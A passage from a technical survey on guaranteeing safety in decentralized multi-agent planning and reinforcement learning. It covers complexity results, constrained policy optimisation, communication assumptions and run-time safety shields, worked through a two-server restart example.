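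The shared joint policy may also be a poor one. In one example, agent 1 sees whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog. It can send the signal "on" or "off", give up points to show agent 2 the pet, or end the game for 1 point. If the game continues, agent 2 earns 10 points for guessing correctly and loses 10 for guessing wrongly. Strangers have no agreed meaning for the signals, so their best option is to show the pet. When showing the pet uses 3 points, high-entropy training finds this solution, which is worth 7. When it uses 8, showing the pet is still worth 2, but the agents learn to end the game for 1. The entropy bonus makes agent 2 sometimes guess wrongly, and at 8 points, showing the pet beats ending the game only if more than 95% of its guesses are right.

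A similar problem appears in Yokai, a newer cooperative game that researchers use as an alternative to Hanabi. Forkel and colleagues found that the gap in Yokai closed only at entropy weights so high that the agents could no longer learn effectively.

Most cross-play tests pair agents trained by the same program with different random seeds, but real partners may come from different developers. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference matters for Other-Play in Yokai in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* They wrote 22 implementations that differed in details such as network type and learning-rate schedule, and trained each one eight times. They discarded 11 whose agents scored below 5 in self-play. In the remaining 11, separately trained agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same implementation and 4.85 with partners from other implementations.

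This is good evidence that programming details matter little here, but every "developer" used the same algorithm in the same game. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) calls cross-play an easy-to-run proxy for playing with completely different agents or with people. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) therefore also pairs agents from different training methods. Its tests with people record both scores and collisions, and the collision counts are more useful for judging safety.

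### Learning within cost limits

All these methods optimize only for reward. In *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021) add limits on each agent's expected total cost. They prove that their exact procedure never lowers the team's expected reward and never exceeds a cost limit, even during training.

The agents update their policies one at a time, in random order. Each looks for a policy that raises the team's reward, but may change its behaviour only a little, so that neither its own costs nor its teammates' can exceed their limits. The proof depends on a bound for each agent's expected cost $J_c$ after a round of updates:

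$$J_c(\bar\pi) \;\le\; J_c(\pi) + L_c + \nu_c \sum_{h=1}^{n} D(\pi^h,\bar\pi^h), \qquad \nu_c = \frac{4\gamma \max |A_c|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

$\pi$ is the old joint policy and $\bar\pi$ is the new one. $L_c$ is the predicted change in cost from the agent's own new policy, assuming the team keeps visiting the same states as before. $D$ measures how much an agent's policy has changed in the state where it changed most (the maximum Kullback–Leibler divergence). $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $A_c$ is how much a single action raises or lowers the expected cost. If the right-hand side stays within the limit, so does the true cost.

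These steps can be extremely small. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a largest cost effect of 1, $\nu_c$ is 39,600. If the current cost is 1 below the limit and $L_c$ is zero, the agents' changes can total at most 1/39,600. An agent that used this whole allowance could shift a 50–50 choice to about 50.4–49.6.

With a limit of zero, the procedure cannot learn. Suppose no agent currently causes any cost, but some action could. Any change in policy then pushes the bound above zero, so the procedure rejects it. Two server agents that always wait would keep waiting forever, and the theorem would hold only because their policies never change.

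The theorem also requires that the starting policy is already within the limits, that every agent sees the full state, and that the program has an exact model of what every action does in every state. It guarantees that reward never falls, but the final policy may still be poor, as when a team stays stuck at 7 points in the climbing game.

Gu and colleagues' neural-network version, MACPO, relaxes these conditions. Each network receives its agent's own observations. The program estimates costs from sampled runs. It limits the average change in behaviour across sampled states rather than the largest change in any state, so behaviour in a rare state can change a lot in one update. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that an update may break a cost limit. When that happens, the program takes a further step to reduce the cost.

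In tests of MACPO, several agents each controlled part of a simulated robot. In one task, the robot ran along a corridor 9 metres wide and incurred a cost whenever it fell over or came within 1.8 metres of a wall. Across five training runs per task, MACPO brought the measured costs close to zero, even from unsafe starting policies, which the theorem does not cover. A simpler version, MAPPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts a penalty during training, did similarly well. Methods that did not account for the cost limits exceeded them by a wide margin, although one of these methods earned the highest reward on every task. These results are encouraging, but they are only measured averages. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says that MAPPO-Lagrangian does not guarantee hard safety constraints.

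Later work has the same gap between proof and practice. *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* (2025) proves the same two properties for an exact optimisation problem of the same kind. In *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chatterji and Acar (2024) make risky actions less likely during learning. They prove that one of their methods converges to an optimal safe policy if it has perfect information about safety and either stores values in a table or uses linear approximations. They describe proving such convergence for neural networks as an unsolved problem. Measured results can also be much weaker under partial observation. For example, Shmueli and Shperberg's teams often failed to meet their casualty limits.

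*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (2024) replaces limits on expected cost with a requirement that applies in every state. The agents learn a region of states where they can remain forever without harm, and then improve their reward inside it. The method enlarges this region until no agent can extend it by changing its own policy alone. It can therefore stop too early for the two overheating servers. If neither agent slows its server, the overheated state lies outside the region, and the agents could bring it inside only by both changing their policies.

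A developer can still try to verify a learned joint policy after training ends, but if the agents keep learning after deployment, each update requires a new check.

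## Restrictions and communication that make planning easier

The tiling proof depends on agents that receive different information, remember it and later have to give matching answers. A designer can try to prevent this by keeping the agents' work apart or by letting them share what they see. According to the argument's sixth premise, such restrictions do not restore a guarantee. Several make planning much easier, and some also make checking easier, but each relies on a condition that someone has to enforce in the real system.

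### Keeping the agents' work apart

Goldman and Zilberstein split the state into one local part per agent, $s = (s_1, s_2)$, and define two kinds of independence. Transitions are independent if each agent's next local state depends only on its own local state and action:

$$\Pr(s_1' \mid s_1, s_2, a_1, a_2, s_2') = \Pr(s_1' \mid s_1, a_1),$$

and likewise for agent 2. Observations are independent if what an agent sees depends only on its own action and its own local state. Two robots driving to a meeting point satisfy both conditions. If they can push obstacles, their transitions become dependent, because both may push the same obstacle from opposite sides. If they carry flashlights, their observations become dependent, because one robot's light affects what the other can see.

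The table combines Goldman and Zilberstein's finite-horizon results with some from Allen and Zilberstein's *Complexity of Decentralized Control*. Rewards are independent if the team does best whenever each agent maximises its own local reward. They are goal-directed if every action has a cost and the team earns a reward only for ending in a goal state.

| Restriction on a Dec-MDP | Complexity of the threshold question |
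|---|---|
| None | NEXP-complete |
| Goal-directed rewards only | NEXP-complete |
| Independent rewards only | NEXP-complete |
| Independent transitions and observations | NP-complete |
| The same, with a single goal and equal action costs | P-complete |
| Independent transitions, observations and rewards | P-complete |
| Free, instant and complete sharing of observations | P-complete |

Independent transitions and observations help because they remove the need for memory. Goldman and Zilberstein prove that each agent in such a Dec-MDP always knows its own local state and can act optimally using only that state and the step number. Its earlier observations add no information about its teammate. An agent with 50 local states that acts for 49 steps therefore needs a table of 2,450 lines, instead of the $5.6 \times 10^{14}$ that the general model can require with only two possible observations.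 The problem remains NP-hard because the shared reward still means that the agents' tables must be chosen jointly, as in Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis's one-step problem. Goldman and Zilberstein left open whether independence helps when even the agents' combined observations do not reveal the full state.

With a single goal and equal action costs, each agent takes the quickest route to its own part of the goal. It never gains by giving up, because every other action has the same cost and no benefit. If two robots can meet at any of several points, a robot that has been unlucky on the way to one might do better to head for another, even though it cannot tell its partner. Planning stays easy if switching is never worthwhile.

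The P-complete cases without communication are of little use for team safety. The goal-directed model has no penalty for robots that collide on the way to their goals, and adding one would make the reward depend on both agents at once. Independent rewards exclude a rule like "never restart both servers at once" for the same reason. With these forms of independence, planning under safety rules about combinations of agents is NP-complete at best.

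A small change to the model makes the two-server example fit the NP-complete case. In the original model, two simultaneous restarts lead to a failed state, so the transitions are dependent. The modeller can instead let both servers carry on and give the team a penalty of 1 whenever both restart together. A joint policy has an expected penalty of zero in the new model exactly when it never causes an outage in the original.

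Independence also makes safety easier to check. Suppose twenty agents have 100 local states each, and the safety rule forbids certain pairs of local states. Each agent acts only on its own state and the step number, so a checker can list the states each agent might be in at each step and then compare the agents two at a time. There are 190 pairs of agents, so this takes at most 190 × 100², or 1.9 million, comparisons per step, although the team has 10⁴⁰ joint states.

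To keep the agents independent in practice, a designer has to separate their power supplies, networks, tools and working areas. If a traffic surge then makes both servers need restarts at the same time, the strict guarantee still holds, because the check covered every possible pair of local states, however unlikely. But a limit on the probability of an outage may no longer hold, because it was calculated by multiplying the two servers' separate probabilities. The strict guarantee fails if one agent can put another into a state that the second agent's local model rules out. For example, one server's restart might draw so much power that the next server restarts by itself.

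### A few remaining links

Allen and Zilberstein show that when a designer cannot separate the agents completely, adding the remaining links to the model can bring back the full difficulty. In one kind of model, some actions succeed only if another agent has already completed an enabling task. In another, one agent's action can take away another's option, as when two otherwise independent people share a rowboat and whoever crosses the stream first leaves the other without it. Both kinds of problem are NEXP-complete, even if every agent knows its own local state and the rewards are independent. The proofs use the links to record each agent's actions in the other agent's state, which is enough to encode the tiling puzzle.

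For the first kind of model, planning is in NP if the number of dependencies grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of states, so that doubling the number of states allows only a fixed number of extra dependencies. Allen and Zilberstein also note that specialised planners have solved many problems of both kinds.

### Sharing every observation

Agents that share all their observations instantly and without penalty can act as a single agent. A Dec-MDP then becomes an MDP, and a general Dec-POMDP becomes a POMDP, because every agent can update the same belief and carry out its part of the best joint action. An agent no longer has to choose one action that suits several possible observations by its teammate, which is what made the tiling puzzle hard.

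For the two servers, one bit per round is enough to match the single controller. The first agent tells the second whether the first server needs a restart. The first agent restarts its server when needed, and the second restarts its own only if that server needs it and the first does not. The team performs one restart whenever at least one server needs it, so the value is 3/4 and the service never fails. Without the bit, the best safe value was 1/2.

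The agents need to send a message in only half of the rounds, because silence can convey the other answer. They could send a warning when the first server needs a restart, or an all-clear when it does not. Both conventions earn the same reward if every message arrives. Suppose each message is lost with probability $q$. With warnings, the service fails in a fraction $q/4$ of rounds, because the second agent takes the silence after a lost warning as permission to restart. With all-clears, a lost message only makes the second agent wait, so the expected reward falls to $3/4 - q/4$ but the service never fails. Choosing by expected reward alone would lead to warnings, the unsafe convention, because lost warnings let both agents restart and so raise the expected reward to $3/4 + q/4$.

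With full sharing, the designer has to give all the agents the same decision procedure, including its rule for ties, and make sure that every message arrives before anyone acts. When both servers need a restart, for example, restarting either one is equally good. If the agents break this tie differently, both servers may restart even though each agent has complete information.

Even agents that share everything still have to solve a POMDP, which is PSPACE-complete for a short horizon. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* shows that near-optimal planning is easier if, whatever the state is, it can be guessed correctly from the latest observation with at least a fixed probability $\rho$. If each server's gauge is wrong one time in ten, the pooled readings are right with probability 0.81. They are wrong five times in a row with probability about 1 in 4,000, so the planner can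 usually rely on one of the last few readings being right, without knowing which. A standard linear programme computes the largest possible $\rho$ in polynomial time.

The resulting running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning the exponent grows slowly, roughly like a power of the logarithm of the problem's size. For a problem of size 1,000, $n^{\log_2 n}$ is about $10^{30}$, which is far below $2^{1000}$ (about $10^{301}$) but still too much for any computer. Such results remove the worst-case barrier but do not guarantee a practical planner. According to *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing*, informative observations and information sharing are both necessary, because if either is missing, even finding an approximate equilibrium is PSPACE-hard.

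### Messages that cost something

Goldman and Zilberstein show that if sending messages reduces the agents' reward, planning with messages is as hard as planning without them. The penalty may be so large that the best policy never sends any, so a planner must also be able to solve the problem without communication. A Dec-MDP with independent transitions and observations likewise stays NP-complete when its agents can share their local states at a penalty.

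They also prove that, if all messages in a Dec-MDP cost the same and each exchange reveals the full state, the agents lose nothing by sending only their latest observation, so a designer doesn't need to invent a richer language. This may change if message costs differ. For example, a robot might do better to send one coordinate than both.

Indirect communication does not make planning easier either. For example, robots that can see each other might agree to use the first robot's position to signal which of two places to meet at. The general model already includes such signals, so the hardness theorem covers them. Goldman and Zilberstein convert direct messages into indirect ones by adding to the state one bit that switches the team between communicating and acting.

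In *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*, Liu, You and Zhang (2026) look for conditions under which agents can efficiently work out what to communicate. An information structure is quasi-classical if, whenever one agent's action affects what another later knows, the second agent also learns what the first knew when it acted. Without this property, the problem is intractable in general. With it and several further conditions, Liu and colleagues show that planning takes quasi-polynomial time in several examples, but violating those conditions can make the problem hard again. In practice, a designer would have to make agents pass on the information behind their actions to every agent those actions affect.

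### When the link fails

A team may also lose its link after planning has assumed it. *Planning Not to Talk* gives a bound for agents that respond by imagining what their teammates would have reported. *Planning Not to Talk* (2022) uses total correlation $C$, which measures how strongly the agents' behaviour depends on one another and is zero if they act independently. If the team reaches its goal without entering a bad state with probability $v_{\text{full}}$ while the link works, its probability without the link is at least

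$$v_{\text{full}} - \sqrt{1 - e^{-C}}.$$

For a team that always succeeds with the link, this bound guarantees a success probability of at least 0.90 without it if $C = 0.01$, but only 0.69 if $C = 0.1$. Limiting the loss to 0.01 requires a $C$ of about 0.0001, so the bound is useful only for teams that hardly need to coordinate.

For the two servers with one shared bit, $C$ is about 0.35, and the bound guarantees only a 0.46 probability of avoiding an outage in a round. The actual probability is 7/8, because the second agent guesses the first server's condition at random and is wrong in some of the dangerous rounds. The all-clear convention gives a higher probability than 7/8, because the second agent waits whenever it hears nothing.

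A planner can account for limits on communication if the designer knows them in advance. *Synthesis of Communication Policies for Multi-Agent Systems Robust to Communication Restrictions* (2025) computes the agents' actions and messages together. In one test, three agents had to cross an intersection, but only two could share their exact locations without a penalty. The method found a plan that succeeded with probability 1 and incurred no communication penalty. A plan chosen for its low total correlation broke the restriction at the second time step, when it needed all three agents to coordinate. The successful plan had a higher total correlation (0.693 compared with 0.591), so minimising total correlation would not have found it.

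### Planning from what everyone knows

Agents may also share some of their information, rather than all or none of it. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, plan for such teams by imagining a coordinator that sees only the information that every agent has. The coordinator gives each agent a prescription, which is a rule that turns the agent's private information into an action. Since every agent has the coordinator's information, each can work out the prescriptions itself, and the team doesn't need a real coordinator.

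In the server example with one shared bit, both agents know whether the first server needs a restart, but only the second agent knows whether the second server does. The first agent has 4 possible rules and the second has 16, so there are 64 joint policies. The coordinator can handle each value of the shared bit separately, choosing one of two actions for the first agent and one of four prescriptions for the second, so it compares only 8 + 8 = 16 options. If the first server needs a restart, the coordinator tells the first agent to restart it and the second to wait. Otherwise, it tells the second agent to restart its server if needed. In Nayyar and colleagues' example, where each agent also has a private bit, the search shrinks from 256 joint policies to 32 pairs of prescriptions.

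Over several steps, the coordinator faces a POMDP. Its hidden state is the state of the world together with the agents' private information, and its actions are prescriptions. *Decentralized stochastic control* (2013) lists delayed and periodic sharing among the arrangements researchers had already handled with variations of this approach.

How much this helps depends on how much information stays private. Suppose each agent has two actions and two possible observations, and everyone learns everything after a delay of $d$ steps. An agent then has $2^d$ possible private histories and $2^{2^d}$ possible prescriptions. The number of prescriptions is 4 for a delay of one step, 256 for three and about 4.3 billion for five.

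According to *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing*, even a single choice of prescriptions is NP-hard with two agents. The paper identifies conditions that make the choice easy. One is that the agents' private information is nested, so that each agent knows everything a less informed teammate knows. A planner can then choose the actions in sequence, because a better informed agent can predict the less informed one's action and adapt to it. The same ordering makes distributed synthesis decidable. Another condition is that only one agent at a time can affect the state and that the rewards add up separately. If the team's observations are also informative enough, near-optimal planning takes quasi-polynomial time. Sharing everything with a one-step delay satisfies neither condition, so it needs further independence between the agents.

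A designer can enforce the second condition with a lock that ignores restart commands sent out of turn. As long as the lock works, it also prevents the outage, whatever policies the agents follow.

Nayyar and colleagues assume that the agents follow a sharing protocol fixed in advance and never forget shared data. The agents' copies of this data must also match. Suppose the servers' needs for a restart are new and independent in every round, and the second agent reads the previous round's bit by mistake. Both agents may then restart their servers at the same time, and the service fails in one round out of eight. Numbering the entries by round would let the second agent notice the old bit and wait.

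### Interchangeable agents

Large teams often contain many agents of the same kind. Karabulut and Braun define a group of agents as interchangeable if all its members have the same actions and observations, and swapping the actions or observations of any two leaves every transition probability, reward and observation probability unchanged. The model then only has to record how many agents take each action, not which ones. For example, there are 495 ways for eight of twelve agents to take action *a* and the other four to take action *b*, and the model can replace these with a single entry.

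Counting actions and observations in this way shrinks the model and reduces the computation needed for evaluation, but the number of policies still grows very quickly. With twelve agents, two actions and two observations, the number of agents that take the first action can be anything from 0 to 12, and so can the number that see the first observation. This gives 13 action counts and 13 observation counts. There are 13¹⁴, or about $3.9 \times 10^{15}$, two-step policies that choose an action count at the start and another after each observation count, compared with about 69 billion joint policies in the original problem.

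Karabulut and Braun address this by counting local policies instead. Each of the twelve agents follows one of the same eight two-step policies, so a planner only has to decide how many agents follow each, which leaves 50,388 possibilities. For a fixed horizon and a fixed number of groups, actions and observations, both the number of joint policies and the running time of their planning method are polynomial in the number of agents.

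The planning horizon remains a problem. With three steps, there are 128 local policies and about $6.7 \times 10^{16}$ ways to divide twelve agents among them. Karabulut and Braun acknowledge that the remaining exponent can be large, and that counting helps only when there are many more agents than groups.

To rely on symmetry, a designer has to make the agents interchangeable in every way that affects safety, including their hardware, software and position in the system. Suppose a model treats twelve servers as identical, and in the model any eight can restart together without an outage. If one server holds a database that the others need, the service fails whenever that server is among the eight. A checker that tested only the number of servers restarting would approve all 495 possible groups of eight, including the 330 that cause an outage.

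## Filters that block unsafe actions at run time

The sixth premise also covers filters that act while the team runs. One such filter, a shield, lets an agent choose only among actions that a program has computed to be safe in a model. The guarantee holds however the agents choose among the permitted actions, so it covers optimal, near-optimal and learned policies, even if the agents keep learning. The premise is therefore false for a team with a suitable shield when "safe" means the strict requirement. But each agent has to apply its part of the shield using only what it sees, and a shield that meets this condition may not exist or may leave the agents unable to do their job.

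### One shield for the whole team

To build a central shield, a program starts with the set $U_0$ of bad states and works backwards. It repeatedly adds every state in which no joint action is certain to avoid the states already in the set:

$$U_{k+1} = U_k \cup \{\, s : \delta(s,a) \cap U_k \neq \emptyset \text{ for every joint action } a \,\},$$

where $\delta(s,a)$ is the set of states that joint action $a$ may lead to. For example, a car 3 metres from a cliff that needs 5 metres to stop has not crashed yet, but braking no longer helps, so the program adds this state to the set. When there is nothing more to add, the shield permits a joint action exactly when it cannot lead into the final set $U$. If a possible starting state lies in $U$, there is no shield.

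For the two servers, the central shield forbids only one of the four joint actions, restarting both servers at once. Suppose each agent still tries to restart its server whenever needed. When both try in the same round, the shield makes one wait. The service never fails, and the team earns 3/4 per round, as much as a single controller that sees both servers. However, the shield has to receive both agents' choices before either takes effect, so the agents need a fast and reliable link to it.

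*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) tested central shields on pairs of agents that had to cross four grid maps without colliding. The shield replaces an unsafe joint action with a safe one that changes as few agents' actions as possible. It also penalises the agents whose actions it changed, so that they learn to choose differently. Unshielded pairs trained with one standard method collided occasionally on every map, while the shielded pairs never did. On three of the maps, the shielded pairs also reached their targets in fewer steps. With a simpler learning method, raising the penalty for collisions instead of using a shield did not reliably prevent them, and on two maps the agents gave up on reaching their targets.

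ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute a central shield for more than two agents on these maps because of state explosion. They instead divided the space into regions and gave each region its own shield, called a factored shield. To cross a border, an agent requests to leave one shield and join the next. If either shield denies the request, the agent stays where it is. Each shield must therefore allow for the possibility that an agent about to leave has to stay.

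Four simulated agents trained with factored shields had no collisions in 20,000 training episodes of two navigation tasks. Without shields, they averaged about 207 collisions in one task and 14,419 in the other. In the second task, the unshielded agents earned more reward despite the collisions. Factored shields save less computation when many agents interact in the same region. Each shield also still needs the intended action of every agent in its region as input.

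### Splitting the shield between the agents

Agents that cannot communicate need local shields, one for each agent. If the central shield permits the set $C(s)$ of joint actions in state $s$, the local shields must offer sets $L_1$ and $L_2$ of individual actions with

$$L_1 \times L_2 \subseteq C(s),$$

so that every combination the agents might choose is safe. Such a pair of sets can be called a safe split. For the two servers, $C(s)$ contains three joint actions, but no split includes all three. If both agents may restart, they may do so together. The best that a split can do is to let one agent choose freely while the other waits.

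In *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Melcer, Amato and Tripakis showed how to derive local shields when all agents see the same safety-relevant information, such as their relative positions. For each situation, their program starts with one safe joint action and tries adding other actions, one agent at a time. It keeps an added action only if every resulting combination is safe. In the server example, it might start with both agents waiting, then allow the first agent to restart as well. It cannot then let the second agent restart too, because both could restart together. Melcer and colleagues say that the first agent now has the "right of way".

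If both agents could see both servers, the right of way could always go to an agent whose server needs a restart, and the agents would earn the same 3/4 with local shields as with the central one. But the program goes through the agents and actions in an arbitrary order, so it might instead give the right of way to the agent whose server is working.

A shield may also need to remember past events, and every agent must be able to update that memory without seeing its teammates' actions. Melcer and colleagues describe agents that each control a water valve and see only whether water flows. Water does not always flow through an open valve, so if an agent's next safe actions depend on whether a teammate's valve was open, the agent cannot identify them from a dry pipe. The program therefore also rejects any added action that would cause such ambiguity.

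In the grid maps, two agents with five actions each have 25 possible joint actions. The central shield permitted 23.30 of them on average and the local shields 22.07. The average loss is small partly because agents that are far apart need no coordination. In the server example, where coordination always matters, the number of permitted joint actions falls from three to two.

Teams with local shields earned about as much reward as teams with central ones. In a harder task, two agents had momentum but could see only their relative positions. From random starting positions, unshielded agents committed 115.7 safety violations per 100 test episodes and earned an average reward of 33.2. With local shields, they committed none and earned 80.5. Unlike the agents' own policies, the shields tracked changes in position and could infer the speeds from them.

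### When the agents see different things

In a general Dec-POMDP, the agents do not share the information that matters for safety. Melcer and colleagues developed shields for this case in 2024, which give each agent a set of permitted actions for each of its own observations. Their program first computes a central shield, then chooses a safe split for every state. An agent may take an action after an observation only if the chosen splits permit it in every state that could have produced that observation. This keeps the agent safe in any of those states, but may leave it with no permitted action.

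The splits for different states therefore have to be compatible. In one of the paper's examples, two agents each have two actions. In one state they must choose the same action, and in another they must choose different ones. Only agent 1 can tell the states apart. If the split for each state makes agent 1 take its first action, agent 2 has no single action that is safe in both states. If the splits fix agent 2's action instead, agent 1 can adapt to it. A program that chose the split for each state separately could easily choose incompatible splits, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of states.

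Melcer and colleagues hand this choice to a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. The variable $x_{s,d}$ is true if the solver chooses split $d$ for state $s$, and $y_{i,o,a}$ is true if agent $i$ may take action $a$ after observation $o$. The formula has three parts:

- For every state $s$, exactly one $x_{s,d}$ is true.
- If split $d$ leaves out action $a$ for agent $i$, then $x_{s,d} \Rightarrow \neg y_{i,o,a}$ for every observation $o$ that agent $i$ might receive in state $s$.
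- For every agent $i$ and observation $o$, at least one $y_{i,o,a}$ is true.

The program considers only splits to which no further action can safely be added. In the one-round server example, each of the four starting states has two such splits, one for each agent that could have the right of way. There are therefore 2⁴ = 16 ways to choose one split per state.

Whatever the solver chooses, one agent must always wait, so the best reward is still 1/2. An agent may restart a server that needs it only if the agent has the right of way both when its server alone needs a restart and when both servers do. In 8 of the 16 choices, neither agent meets this condition, so neither may ever restart a server that needs it. The solver may still return one of these safe but useless shields, because all 16 choices satisfy the formula, which requires only that each agent always has some permitted action.

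The hardest tests used the Flashlight task. Two agents cross a square room, must move at every step, and can see only adjacent squares. Each has a flashlight that reveals the other agent up to five squares away for one step and then must recharge. Choosing splits arbitrarily did not produce shields for this task, but using the SAT solver did. Melcer and colleagues also built shields whose permitted actions depend on the latest observation and one or two earlier ones. The table gives average rewards in the 6 by 6 room with random starting positions. The last column also gives the number of safety violations per 100 test episodes, which was zero with every shield.

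| Steps to recharge | Local, no memory | Local, one earlier observation | Local, two earlier observations | Central | No shield (violations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65.4 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 84.7 | 83.4 (7.2) |
| 4 | 53.1 | 68.5 | 72.0 | 83.7 | 82.7 (5.1) |
| 5 | −20.6 | 56.0 | 67.1 | 81.6 | 83.5 (5.2) |
| 6 | −23.8 | 30.0 | 62.9 | 76.9 | 83.5 (5.5) |

Local shields lower agents' scores slightly when the agents can look often, but sharply when they cannot. Memory recovers much of the loss, because an agent that has just seen its teammate can move safely for a few steps after the light goes out. But remembering one earlier observation was not enough in a 10 by 10 room where the light took four steps to recharge. Shielded agents scored −55.1 on average there, while unshielded agents scored 49.8 but committed 6.4 violations per 100 episodes.

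Memory also makes the shields harder to compute. For the smaller room, the formula had about 15,000 variables without memory, 603,000 with one earlier observation and 25.8 million with two. The time to split the central shield rose from less than 0.1 seconds to 3 and then 273 seconds.

### What a reported failure means

Finding local shields for agents with different observations is undecidable. Melcer and colleagues' program always stops, so it must sometimes report failure even though a shield exists.

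The undecidability result applies to shields whose memory has no fixed limit. A shield without memory assigns one of finitely many sets of actions to each of finitely many observations, so a program could in principle try every such shield. For the two servers, each agent has two observations and three non-empty sets of actions, so there are 3² = 9 local shields per agent and 9² = 81 pairs. There are also finitely many shields that use a fixed number of earlier observations, although the count soon becomes enormous as that number grows.

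A reported failure can therefore mean that no local shields exist, that the agents need more memory than the program allowed, or that the model is too coarse. For example, a model that treats all positions in which the agents are at least two squares apart as a single state may lose distinctions that the shield needs.

The program can fail to find even a memoryless shield that exists, because it splits the central shield instead of searching for local shields directly. Suppose two robots can move around a warehouse safely, except in one dark corridor where only a controller that sees both could steer them. The central shield permits them to enter. Local shields could keep them out, but the formula also requires a permitted action for every observation inside the corridor. If any of these observations has no such action, the solver reports failure, even though robots that stayed out of the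 corridor would never need one.

### Shields that remember

*Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) gives each local shield a finite memory of the whole run so far. A designer first writes a short program that says which states the team may enter next, possibly with different rules for different situations. Software turns the program into a central shield with finitely many memory states. Each local shield tracks which of these memory states are consistent with its agent's observations and permits only actions that are safe in all of them.

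This works even for agents that see nothing. In one example, two such agents must reach their targets on a small grid without colliding. Their observations never change, so shields that depend only on the latest observation cannot guide them. The designer instead specifies a safe sequence of three moves, and each local shield counts the steps. Shields could make the two server agents take turns in the same way.

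Yang and Yoshida tested more general shields by letting agents choose at random among the permitted actions. Their cautious shield has one rule for all situations, which often leaves the agents able only to stay where they are. Their permissive shield has a separate rule for each combination of observations the agents might receive. The table covers 4 by 4 grids with nine obstacles, and the radius is how many squares away an agent can see.

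| Agents | Radius | Shield | Runs with a collision | Runs in which the shield offered no safe action | Runs in which all agents reached their targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | none | 0.727 | 0 | 0.273 |
| 2 | 2 | cautious | 0 | 0 | 0.051 |
| 2 | 2 | permissive | 0 | 0 | 0.929 |
| 2 | 0 | permissive | 0 | 0.325 | 0.295 |
| 3 | – | none | 0.969 | 0 | 0.031 |
| 3 | 1 | cautious | 0 | 0 | 0.006 |
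| 3 | 1 | permissive | 0 | 0.414 | 0.256 |
| 3 | 2 | permissive | 0 | 0.022 | 0.533 |

With two agents that see two squares, the permissive shield is better. It prevents every collision, and the agents reach their targets more than three times as often as without a shield. With three agents that see only one square, neither shield is satisfactory. The team almost never finishes with the cautious shield, and the permissive shield has no safe action left in 41% of runs.

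The zero in the collision column is less reassuring for those runs, because a real robot has to do something even when its shield allows no action. Stopping may not be safe, since the central shield can let one robot move into a square that another is about to leave, and the two collide if the second robot stops. A designer would need a fallback that is safe for the whole team.

The permissive shield fails when an agent considers several situations possible and no single action is permitted in all of them. Yang and Yoshida choose the permitted sets for each situation separately, always taking the largest safe split. For future work, they suggest using the SAT-based method, which might avoid some of these failures by choosing splits that are compatible across situations.

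Training does not make up for a shield that forbids too much. On 3 by 3 grids, agents trained under the cautious shield did only slightly better than random agents under the same shield. Agents that used the permissive shield, either during training or only afterwards, reached their targets most often and never collided.

### Promises between agents

All these methods except factored shields begin with a central shield, which can be too large to compute. Compositional methods build each agent's shield from a smaller model, using guarantees about what the other agents will do.

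Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, use the example of a line of cars. Each car must stay behind the one in front without falling 200 metres back. It sees only the distance to that car and both cars' speeds. A car in the middle cannot guarantee this on its own, because the car behind might hit it and bring it to a standstill. The last car has nobody behind it, so its shield can guarantee a safe distance without assuming anything. The shield of the car ahead can then assume that the last car will keep that distance, and so on up the line. This is called assume-guarantee reasoning.

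Local shields take far less time to compute than a central one. For two controlled cars behind a third, with the maximum distance reduced to 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes and the local shields took 3 seconds. With the full 200 metres, Brorholt and colleagues stopped the central computation after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. A local shield for the full distance took 6.5 seconds, and the same shield worked for all nine controlled cars in a line of ten.

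The experiments also compared shielded cars with cars trained by MAPPO, a widely used learning method, with a penalty for unsafe states but no shield. A run's score was the sum of the distances between the cars, and lower scores were better. The best unshielded team scored 16,854, compared with 26,435 for the best shielded team, but it did so by driving so close together that the cars risked a crash. In a second task, a network of ten chemical production units, the best shielded team did better, scoring 172 compared with 291 for the best unshielded team. A shield can reduce performance, but it can also improve it by leaving the agents fewer actions to learn about.

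The order of the promises prevents circular reasoning. Without it, two server agents could each be allowed to restart because each assumes the other will wait. Each agent's reasoning would be correct given its assumption, but together they would bring the service down.

Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, allow promises that depend on each other by checking them all at once. A contract contains one promise $\varphi_i$ for each agent, and the promises together must imply the team's safety requirement $\Phi$:

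$$\varphi_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \varphi_n \Rightarrow \Phi.$$

A program then looks for a set of states in which no agent has broken a promise and a safe split always keeps the team inside the set. If the set contains the starting state, the contract is certified. The faulty reasoning about the servers fails this test because no split lets both agents restart safely. A contract in which the second agent promises to always wait passes and lets the first agent restart.

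In one test, two agents stand on pressure plates to hold doors open while a third runs through. The safety requirement is that the runner can always get back until it reaches the goal. A shield that allowed for the others stepping off at any moment would have to keep the runner out of the doorways. Once the others commit to staying on their plates, the runner can go through. In three of six benchmark tasks, ordinary local shields, which allow for anything a teammate might do, could not enforce the chosen safety requirement. For the largest versions of the tasks, the program examined up to 12,001 contracts and certified up to 390.

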